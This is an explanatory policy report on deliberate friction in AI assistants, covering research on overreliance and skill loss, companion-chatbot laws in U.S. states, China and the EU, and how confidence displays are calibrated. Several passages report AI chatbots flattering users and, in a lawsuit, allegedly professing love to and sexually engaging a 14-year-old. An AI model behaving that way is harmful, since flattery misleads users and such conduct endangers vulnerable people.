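# Should regulators require deliberate friction in AI assistants, and what would compliance look like?

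## What deliberate friction is and what it is meant to prevent

Deliberate friction is a design feature that adds a step, a delay or a piece of information to an AI assistant so that the user thinks before acting on an answer. Examples range from a reminder under the text box to check important facts to a tutoring program that makes a student attempt a problem before it shows the solution. A friction mandate is a law that requires providers of AI products to include such features. Several American states have passed one for companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship with the user. It is harder to say whether regulators should also require friction in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

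Deliberate friction runs against the habits of software design, which usually favours fewer steps. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) argues for putting some steps back. A waiting period, for instance, restores the chance to reconsider that Amazon's one-click ordering removes. The paper classifies friction by its effect on behaviour, such as curbing an impulse or interrupting automatic action, but a regulator needs to classify it by what the provider has to build.

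### Four kinds of feature

An uncertainty display shows how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be wrong. It can be a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or coloured text. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used colour to highlight words according to the probability that the language model had assigned to them while writing.

One form of deliberate friction is the counter-argument, where the assistant shows its answer alongside a case against it or a rival answer. News recommenders that add an opposing view use a similar, older technique. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, can also do this by offering a choice of plans instead of a single plan to approve.

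Verification prompts and forced pauses ask the user to do something before continuing. The mildest version is a fixed notice that the assistant can make mistakes, which cannot help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one because it is the same under every answer. More demanding versions, called cognitive forcing functions, make the user reason before accepting a suggestion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several: writing down a view before seeing the machine's, answering a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?", or explicitly confirming a consequential action before an agent takes it.

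Repeated reminders and breaks target how long a person uses the product. At intervals, the product tells the user that it is not human, or suggests or imposes a break. *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (Subramanian, 2026) describes Washington State's new law on companion chatbots, which requires such a notice at least every three hours, and every hour for minors. These measures fit the definition of friction a little loosely, because they interrupt a session rather than a decision.

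All four leave the user free to get the answer and act on it. By contrast, a refusal withholds the answer, an age limit keeps a person out, and a content ban forbids an output whoever asks for it. Those measures decide for the user and need a different defence. Statutes often combine friction with other measures. Washington's, for example, also prohibits sexually explicit content and manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors. Some products are borderline cases. A tutor that holds back the solution until the student has tried is using friction, but it would be refusing if it never gave the solution.

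### Wrong answers accepted

People tend to follow a machine's suggestion without weighing other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Overreliance is the act of accepting a wrong suggestion, as distinct from a feeling of trust in the machine. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it, despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

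Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow an AI assistant's answer when it is wrong. In their first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could open a ChatGPT window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. These participants opened the window on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

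People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so they did worse with a faulty chatbot than with none. They also reported average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

The experimenters planted errors in about half of the answers, on puzzles designed to mislead, so the results don't measure how often an assistant misleads people in ordinary use. Today's models also make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, the model in the experiment. But the 79.8% figure describes how people respond to an error when they encounter one, and a better model would not obviously improve that response. Ibrahim and colleagues expect better models to make it worse, because the errors that remain look more convincing.

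*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether users learn from experience to discount a bad assistant. Participants discussed a series of questions with an advisor, in most cases a chatbot instructed to argue for a set answer. When participants found out after each conversation whether they had got the question right, they went along with reliable chatbots 67% of the time and with always-wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they no longer favoured the reliable chatbots, going along with them 38% of the time and with the always-wrong ones 48% of the time.

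In the first two experiments, the instructions told all participants, much as a notice would, that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Because everyone read this warning, the results cannot show how much it helped, but people plainly still made many mistakes. The 48% is probably higher than it would be with ordinary assistants, because these chatbots were told to persuade and allowed to invent facts.

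### Skills not learned, or lost

An assistant can also do harm by giving correct answers if the user needed to learn how to produce them. In Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education and selected 52 that could test cause and effect. Their main conclusion is that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce their work, though neither use helps consistently.

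Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematics platform that American schools and colleges use. Of the studies in the review, theirs should be the most convincing to readers who doubt evidence from laboratory puzzles. Some of the platform's practice problems were text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph ones, and in supervised tests they did worse on the text problems relative to the graph ones. A general decline in effort or teaching would not easily explain that gap.

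Using AI does not in itself harm learning. Walker and colleagues also report two studies in which American college students used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material and then did better on tests without AI. The economist David Deming argued in January 2026 that AI "removes all the friction" from learning, but he became somewhat more hopeful after reading more than 75 studies (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*). When AI use does harm learning, friction does not reliably fix the problem. Requiring American college students to attempt a task before they could open the AI did not significantly improve their learning. In another study, students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better than students whose chatbots withheld the answer and offered hints.

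People can also lose skills they already have. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. People don't much mind that calculators have weakened mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that AI is not yet reliable enough to excuse a similar loss of reasoning and judgement. Losing these skills also makes other kinds of friction less useful, since a prompt to check an answer does little for someone who can no longer check it.

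### Excessive use and attachment

Attachment can do harm through a pattern of replies that may each be harmless. A user comes to depend on a chatbot for emotional support, and it may crowd out other people. The best-known case is Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot professed love for him and had sexual conversations with him. According to the lawsuit, the site already carried a small notice that everything its characters said was fiction. Subramanian, a product designer, takes the case as a sign that reminders don't address the problem, because users of these products generally know they are talking to a machine.

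A lawsuit cannot show how common the harm is, and the evidence here is much weaker than for wrong answers. Two trials in the Stanford review found some benefits instead. Chan and colleagues (2026) gave university students AI companions for two weeks, and every version increased students' confidence in their social abilities, though effects on mood varied. In a six-week trial by Cachia and colleagues (2025), a well-being app improved students' resilience and sense of connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Both trials were short and gave college students products built to support well-being, so the results may not apply to a lonely teenager who spends hours a day with a romantic character.

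Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the known instances of dependence are often isolated, but they argue for acting anyway, on the ground that slow harms become visible only after they have spread. That argument can justify a cheap precaution, but it is weak support for an expensive or intrusive one.

### Too much reliance and too little

Friction that makes users more careful can also make them reject good answers. Rejecting an AI answer that is right is underreliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right and 100 wrong, and that a friction feature changes what users accept:

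| | Without friction | With friction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 855 | 810 | −45 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 45 | 90 | +45 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Mistaken decisions in total | 115 | 140 | +25 |

The share of wrong answers that users accept falls from 70% to 50%. Users catch 20 more errors but also reject 45 more right answers, so they make more mistaken decisions overall. The feature may still be worth having, because accepting a wrong dose of medicine can kill someone, while rejecting a correct recipe wastes a few minutes. Judging the feature therefore requires some estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as a count of the mistakes.

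The result also depends on how accurate the assistant is, so a rule written for a weak model can become a bad tradeoff as models improve. At the same acceptance rates, if the assistant is right 700 times in 1,000, friction leads users to catch 60 more errors and reject 35 more right answers. If it is right 980 times, they catch 4 more errors and reject 49 more right answers.

The table is simpler than real use, because a user who rejects a wrong answer does not always find the right one. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, participants who consulted a faulty chatbot followed its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

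People can reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct solution and told them immediately whether they had succeeded. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group, and followed more of its right ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%). An assistant cannot give this feedback, because a provider that could immediately tell which answers were wrong would correct them.

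The details of a feature also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants checked AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Those using a design called "WhatIf" accepted faulty drafts most often, and those using "Assumptions" least often, a small but statistically significant difference. Either design would satisfy a law that required only "a cognitive forcing function".

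### Whether firms would add friction unprompted

A mandate is unnecessary if firms would deal with the harm themselves. Supporters of regulation doubt that they would, because users like smooth, agreeable products. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots endorsed what users said more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering models. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance. If developers then train models on users' approval, they build these preferences into the product. Bellwether, an American education non-profit, makes a similar complaint about classroom tools, many of which it says are "built to please users". Firms that depend on subscriptions or advertising also want people to come back, and a break sends them away. This last point is an inference from business models, not a measured loss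 of revenue.

I would be a mistake to rest the argument on taste alone, though, since people are entitled to prefer convenience.

The more serious problem is that users often cannot tell what they are missing. Shaw and Nave's participants grew more confident while the chatbot misled them, and Walker and colleagues found that students often enjoy learning with AI more but do not learn more. Buyers who do not notice a harm will not pay to avoid it, even if, on reflection, they would want to.

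One argument against requiring friction is that firms have their own reasons to earn users' trust. A hospital or law firm harmed by an assistant's errors can switch providers. Providers already show some warnings, such as the notice under ChatGPT's text box, and many agents ask for permission before they act. Some experimental evidence suggests that bad products lose influence over their users. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after each question, and the always-wrong chatbot's success rate in influencing them fell from 56% to 35% over four questions.

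That discipline works only where users discover the mistakes. They can see within minutes that code fails to run, but advice about diet, money or a career may take years to prove wrong, and advice about a quarrel may never do so. Firms have also mostly chosen the warnings that interrupt users least. Mitchell and colleagues object that providers tell users to double-check but give them almost no means of doing it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) recommends going further, with pauses, signals of uncertainty and prompts to reconsider, although Shaw and Nave, whose research it presents, tested none of these. The case that the market will provide too little friction is therefore strongest for consumers who seek personal advice, and weakest for professional buyers who check the output and bear the consequences of its errors.

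## Taking stock of the rules passed, proposed and vetoed

Legislators have written far more rules about children and companion chatbots than about wrong answers. Among U.S. bills, New York's A3411 came closest to requiring a general accuracy warning. It passed the legislature in March 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November.

### New York's accuracy warning

In 2024 Meta's AI assistant generated false sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators. Two of them, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, responded with a bill requiring AI companies to warn users about errors, as Campbell reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Vanel introduced the Assembly version in January 2025, and legislators amended it twice.

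The final text, the New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), required only that the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system "clearly and conspicuously display a notice on the system's user interface" that its outputs may be inaccurate. The bill did not specify the notice's size, position or frequency. It covered systems that generate images, video and audio as well as text, with no exemption for fiction or art. Each failure to show a user the notice was a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1,000, so a firm that left it out once for each of 10,000 users could have owed $10 million.

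Such a notice is about the mildest friction a law could require, and ChatGPT already shows one. The bill would have changed more for products such as Grok, which, according to Campbell, has a warning in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type.

The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology firms lobbied against it, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor. In her statement of 20 November, Hochul objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would have put warnings on artistic material never meant to be factual, possibly in breach of free-speech protections. She did not reject the idea of warning people. Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise in 2027. A bill limited to factual answers would meet Hochul's objection in theory, but someone would have to decide which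 replies count as factual, because the same assistant writes short stories and explains tax rules, sometimes in one conversation.

### Reminders, breaks and time limits

New York has had a law on companion chatbots since November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The rule covers adults as well as children. It applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

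California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a reminder at least every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are minors. The message is different too, telling them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. For everyone else, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled.

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors with much stricter ones. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for no more than one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations are also off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. The operator must still remind the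 child "periodically" during long conversations that they are talking to an AI, but SB 1119 removes the three-hour interval without setting a new one.

The hourly limit forces a break and then lets the child return, which makes it friction. The law does not define a session or set a minimum length for the break, so an operator might argue that a minute is enough. The daily limit keeps the child out until the next day, which is closer to an age restriction. It covers only the chatbots under one operator's control, so a teenager can use up two hours with one company and move on to another.

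Adults may feel the effects too. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. If it gives everyone the protections, it can lift the default limits only for users it actually knows are not children. Few operators would choose to cut off paying adults after two hours, so the result is probably more age checking.

SB 1119 will apparently leave California with no statutory duty to remind minors to take a break for the first six months of 2027. Its time limits and reminders start on 1 July 2027, but the clause deleting the old duties has no delayed date, and California laws without an urgency clause normally take effect on the following 1 January. The general disclosure rule and the duty to maintain a suicide-prevention protocol continue throughout.

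SB 1119 also contains two duties that are unusual among these laws. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests don't measure whether the features do any good, which is harder to establish. Starting in 2029, larger operators must also pay for independent audits.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion laws that states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, but some require this only at the outset and others require repeated or persistent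 notices. Washington requires a reminder for minors every hour, compared with every three hours under SB 243.

Whether these laws apply to ChatGPT depends on how they define a companion chatbot. Most cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language that covers any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which includes general-purpose assistants. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, supports the broader approach. It found no meaningful policy distinction between products sold as companions and general chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same underlying models and design features.

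According to JCOTS, several states focused their new rules on children because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety protections. The evidence alone would not have led states to focus on minors, since the study also found documented emotional harm among adults and described the scientific evidence on minors as limited.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed a shorter interval in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The provider would have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, for example with a pop-up. It would also have to remind users that they were talking to an AI when they first used the service, when they logged in again, and when it detected signs of dependence. That last trigger responds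 to the user's behaviour, unlike a timer, but it would require the provider to monitor people for signs of attachment. The government issued final measures in 2026, and a firm designing for China would need to check the interval there, because the two-hour figure comes from the draft.

### Rules on how the assistant talks

New York has now gone further than requiring reminders, which interrupt a conversation without changing what the chatbot says. From 1 January 2027, S9051B bars operators from giving minors any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, about three weeks before she vetoed the accuracy warning. The Assembly had passed it unanimously in June, despite what its sponsor there, Alex Bores, called significant opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in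 NY Bill*.

One of the twelve is output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy". Banning flattery adds no step or delay, so it is not friction in the strict sense, but it addresses the same problem, since a chatbot that praises a bad idea gives the user less reason to stop and think. The text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), also bars a chatbot from implying that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user, and from using health or personal information that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

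Despite its title, the law covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", not only companions. It exempts customer service and research or technical help, but only if the system cannot respond on other topics. A general-purpose assistant can respond on almost anything, so it is not exempt.

The age rule widens the law further, to cover adults whose age an operator has not checked. An operator may offer the twelve features, which include flattery, only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and does not know the user to be a minor. A user's own statement that they are an adult is not enough.

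The text defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI governance, told the Associated Press that the broad wording raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Telling a student that an essay is well organised might be accurate feedback or flattery, depending on the essay. With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious firm might remove praise altogether.

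The law could also hinder useful friction. It bars output framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", so an assistant that challenges a teenager's plan with "I think you're wrong" might break the rule. Giving reasons against the plan without framing them as the assistant's own opinion should be safer.

California's equivalent in SB 1119 is less strict. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent praise or flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context". That leaves room for deserved praise and occasional failures, but makes a violation harder to prove. The bill applies the same standard to chatbots that discourage children from taking breaks or encourage them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

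### The European Union

One provision of the EU's AI Act, Article 14, directly addresses automation bias. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of that bias. The article does not prescribe a feature for this purpose. A provider might display the system's confidence level, train the overseers, or require them to record their own judgement first.

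Article 14 does not cover ordinary conversations with a general-purpose assistant, and it does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies more widely but requires less. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it probably is to someone who has deliberately opened ChatGPT. Providers don't have to repeat the notice at set intervals or warn that the system can make errors.

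Two newer proposals concern the time people spend with a product. The European Commission presented the KIDS Act, on children's online safety, on 17 September 2026. Shortly before that, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026) reported on a draft that would restrict chatbots, online games and social media for children under 15, which would be an age limit rather than friction. On 11 November the Commission followed with the Digital Fairness Act, a broad revision of consumer law. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes these two proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

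Article 17 is the part of the Digital Fairness Act closest to a friction mandate. It would require services to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, whether the firm intended that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The article covers autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. A Chinese newspaper report on the leaked draft describes these interactions as ones in which an AI system simulates a human relationship to keep the user engaged (张, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, 2026).

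This is possible because another clause in the proposal would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). Consumer law traditionally concerns decisions such as whether to buy. With the change, a chatbot that uses emotional appeals to keep someone talking could come under consumer law even if that person spends no more money. The Commission could also update Article 17 later without new legislation.

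An off switch is a weak form of protection because it changes nothing until the user finds it and decides to use it. The people who most need to spend less time with a chatbot may be the least likely to use it. An off switch is also harder to picture in a chatbot than in a video feed. Turning off autoplay stops the next video, but a chatbot simulates a relationship through its tone, memory and questions, so the firm would have to supply a plainer version of the same product.

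The Commission considered a stronger rule that would have required firms to switch off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. It rejected this in its impact assessment, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She finds the reasoning hard to accept, noting that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in to such features. Those respondents chose to answer the consultation and already wanted the EU to act, so the figure is a poor guide to what consumers in general want. Her employer, the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), had also lobbied for the stronger rule.

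Still, the Commission's caution looks a little odd given its own estimates. The impact assessment puts the benefit of the whole package at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of consumers' time, while 张 reports a recurring compliance cost of €678 million a year. But those totals cover everything from subscriptions to loot boxes, with no separate figures for Article 17, so they don't show that default-off would have been worth its cost.

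None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as short for a law that would require so many firms to redesign their interfaces. The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in cases it enforces itself.

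### Proposals that go further

Consumer and digital rights groups want the default that the Commission rejected. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, recommends that businesses disable addictive design by default. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) would apply the same default to features that encourage people to spend time or money, and would presume some addictive designs unfair. Both proposals concern how long people use a service, and would do little for someone who asks one question and gets a wrong answer.

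Stefano Valente's "Right to Friction" addresses how people think about answers. It is one individual's proposal, drafted with help from AI and posted on a European Commission discussion forum (Futurium's *The Right to Friction*), and the Commission has not adopted it. Valente argues that commercial assistants remove challenge and counter-argument because doing so keeps people engaged, and that the harm builds up over thousands of conversations.

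His most practical idea is friction on demand. Users could ask an assistant to challenge their reasoning or withhold approval, and the provider would have to show in a formal assessment that the assistant can do this. Providers would also have to tell users about the option at sign-up and periodically afterwards. Because users choose the friction, it wouldn't delay people who don't want it. Its weakness, which the off switch shares, is that people who are confident in a wrong answer have little reason to ask for a challenge.

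Valente also wants regulators to classify companion chatbots as high-risk under the AI Act, and providers to disclose how they design a chatbot's emotional responses. Large deployers would report measures of users' autonomy and log how often users ask for a challenge. One of the reported measures would be a "deliberation deficit", which he defines as

Δ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ max(0, F_th − F(s)) · A(s) ds

Here F(s) is the friction the system provides at time s, F_th is the minimum a person needs to think independently, and A(s) is the user's level of autonomy. Whenever friction falls below the minimum, the shortfall adds to the total, and extra friction later never reduces the total.

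A regulator could not use this formula as it stands, because Valente gives no unit or test for any of the three quantities. The weighting also conflicts with his argument that people with less capacity for deliberation will build up the deficit fastest, since multiplying by autonomy gives them a smaller deficit for the same shortfall. He also describes a mathematical threshold at which stable dependence turns into compulsive use, and offers it as a basis for technical standards, but his two equations do not produce one. For any positive values, they have one stable steady state and one unstable one, and neither changes stability at the point he names. The proposals for friction on demand and disclosure do not depend on the mathematics.

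### The rules compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Feature | Who is covered | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, A3411-B | Notice that outputs may be inaccurate | All users of generative AI | Vetoed 20 November 2026 | $1,000 for each user and instance |
| New York, companion law | Notice at the start and every three hours that the chatbot is not human | All users of companion chatbots | In force since November 2025 | $15,000 a day |
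| New York, S9051B | Ban on flattery, claims of emotion and ten other features | Minors, and users whose age the operator has not checked | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 243 | Break reminder every three hours | Known minors using companion chatbots | In force; SB 1119 deletes this duty, apparently from January 2027 | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
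| California, SB 1119 | One-hour sessions, two hours a day, periodic AI notices, limits on flattery | Minors using companion chatbots, and users of unknown age | Signed; main duties start 1 July 2027 | $5,000 per child for negligent violations, $15,000 for intentional ones |
| Washington | AI notice every three hours, hourly for minors | Users of companion chatbots | Takes effect in 2027 | Set by state consumer protection law |
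| Hawaii and eight other states | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, repeated in some states | Users of companion chatbots, usually with extra duties toward minors | Hawaii in force; the others take effect in 2027 | Varies |
| China, measures on human-like AI | Prompt to pause after two hours, in the December 2025 draft | Users of human-like AI services | Final measures issued in 2026 | Suspension of the service, in the draft |
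| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias | People overseeing high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, AI Act Article 50 | Notice that the user is interacting with an AI | People who interact directly with AI systems | In application since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
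| EU, KIDS Act | Age restrictions on chatbots, in an earlier draft | Children under 15, in that draft | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Depends on the final text |
| EU, Digital Fairness Act Article 17 | Off switch for addictive features, including certain AI interactions | Consumers | Proposed 11 November 2026 | 6% of worldwide turnover |

No law now in force requires a general-purpose assistant to show how uncertain a particular answer is, present a counter-argument or prompt the user to check. Article 50 does cover such assistants, but the notice it requires only tells users that they are dealing with a machine, and people who know that can still accept a wrong answer. Regulators who want to require any of these features can draw on experiments.

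## Choosing a feature: showing how uncertain an answer is

An uncertainty display can help only if the assistant is less confident when it is wrong and users treat those less confident answers differently. The best current models' confidence matches their accuracy fairly well on short factual questions, but much worse on logic problems. Experiments on users have had mixed results, and in one of them a fixed warning did best, although it was the least informative display.

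### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. A provider can turn those probabilities into a confidence figure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this for multiple-choice questions by rescaling the probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D to add up to one. A rescaled probability of 0.46 for C meant the model's confidence in C was 46%. For short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of those two replies.

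Using token probabilities to show uncertainty takes very little computing, but companies often don't give outsiders the token probabilities of their commercial models. That is a problem for auditors and for firms that build on someone else's model, though not for the developer. A more basic weakness is that a token probability measures how likely the model is to choose a word, not how likely the statement is to be true. A model may split its probability between "big" and "large" when either would make the sentence true, and it may give a false date a probability close to one.

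A developer can also instruct the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This adds a few words of output and works with any model. But the model has learned to write this number as it writes any other text, so the number isn't guaranteed to match the token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a high number may mean little more than that the model will stick to its answer.

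The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten match, the confidence is 80%. Ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one, and long answers also require a way to judge whether two different wordings mean the same thing. Repetition can expose a guess that changes each time, but it misses an error that the model makes every time. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot confidently counting two Rs in "strawberry". If the chatbot gave that answer all ten times, this method would report 100% confidence.

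### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

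Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, conf(Bₘ) is the bin's average stated confidence and acc(Bₘ) is the share of its answers that are right. With invented figures for 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 425 (85%) | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 75% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
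| 55% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| All | 1,000 | 755 (75.5%) | | **0.075** |

The stated confidence is off by 7.5 percentage points on average. The formula doesn't account for direction, so the average doesn't show that this assistant is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the lowest.

ECE also doesn't show how well the figures help a user decide what to check. Someone who checked every answer below 95% would look up 500 answers and find 170 errors, but would miss the 75 errors that carried the highest figure. An assistant that is right 75.5% of the time could have an ECE of zero by stating that figure for every answer, but this wouldn't help users choose which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than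 a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The assistant in the table scores 0.64.

Real systems do somewhat better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reviewed published results and found scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, across several methods of producing the figure. That is still too low for automatic filtering. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. A display avoids that loss by leaving every answer visible, but users then have to decide for themselves which answers to trust.

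### How current models score

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were puzzles or calculations, and others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

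Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so part of this gap reflects weaker answers. Even so, a provider that gives free users a cheaper model could also be giving them a much less reliable display of uncertainty.

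The accuracy of a model's stated confidence depends as much on the type of question as on the model. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.483 on logic problems when it stated its confidence before solving them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, so working through the problem made its confidence less accurate. Both models did better on trivia. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 0.94 across five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 0.48 for other models. The two papers' results are compatible, because confidence can rise and fall with accuracy and still be far too high. The second paper also found that overconfidence grew as one set of tasks got harder, which is when users most need a warning.

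A good average can hide large errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had a respectable average calibration error of 0.12 on proof problems, but at some confidence levels they were off by 0.5 and 0.75.

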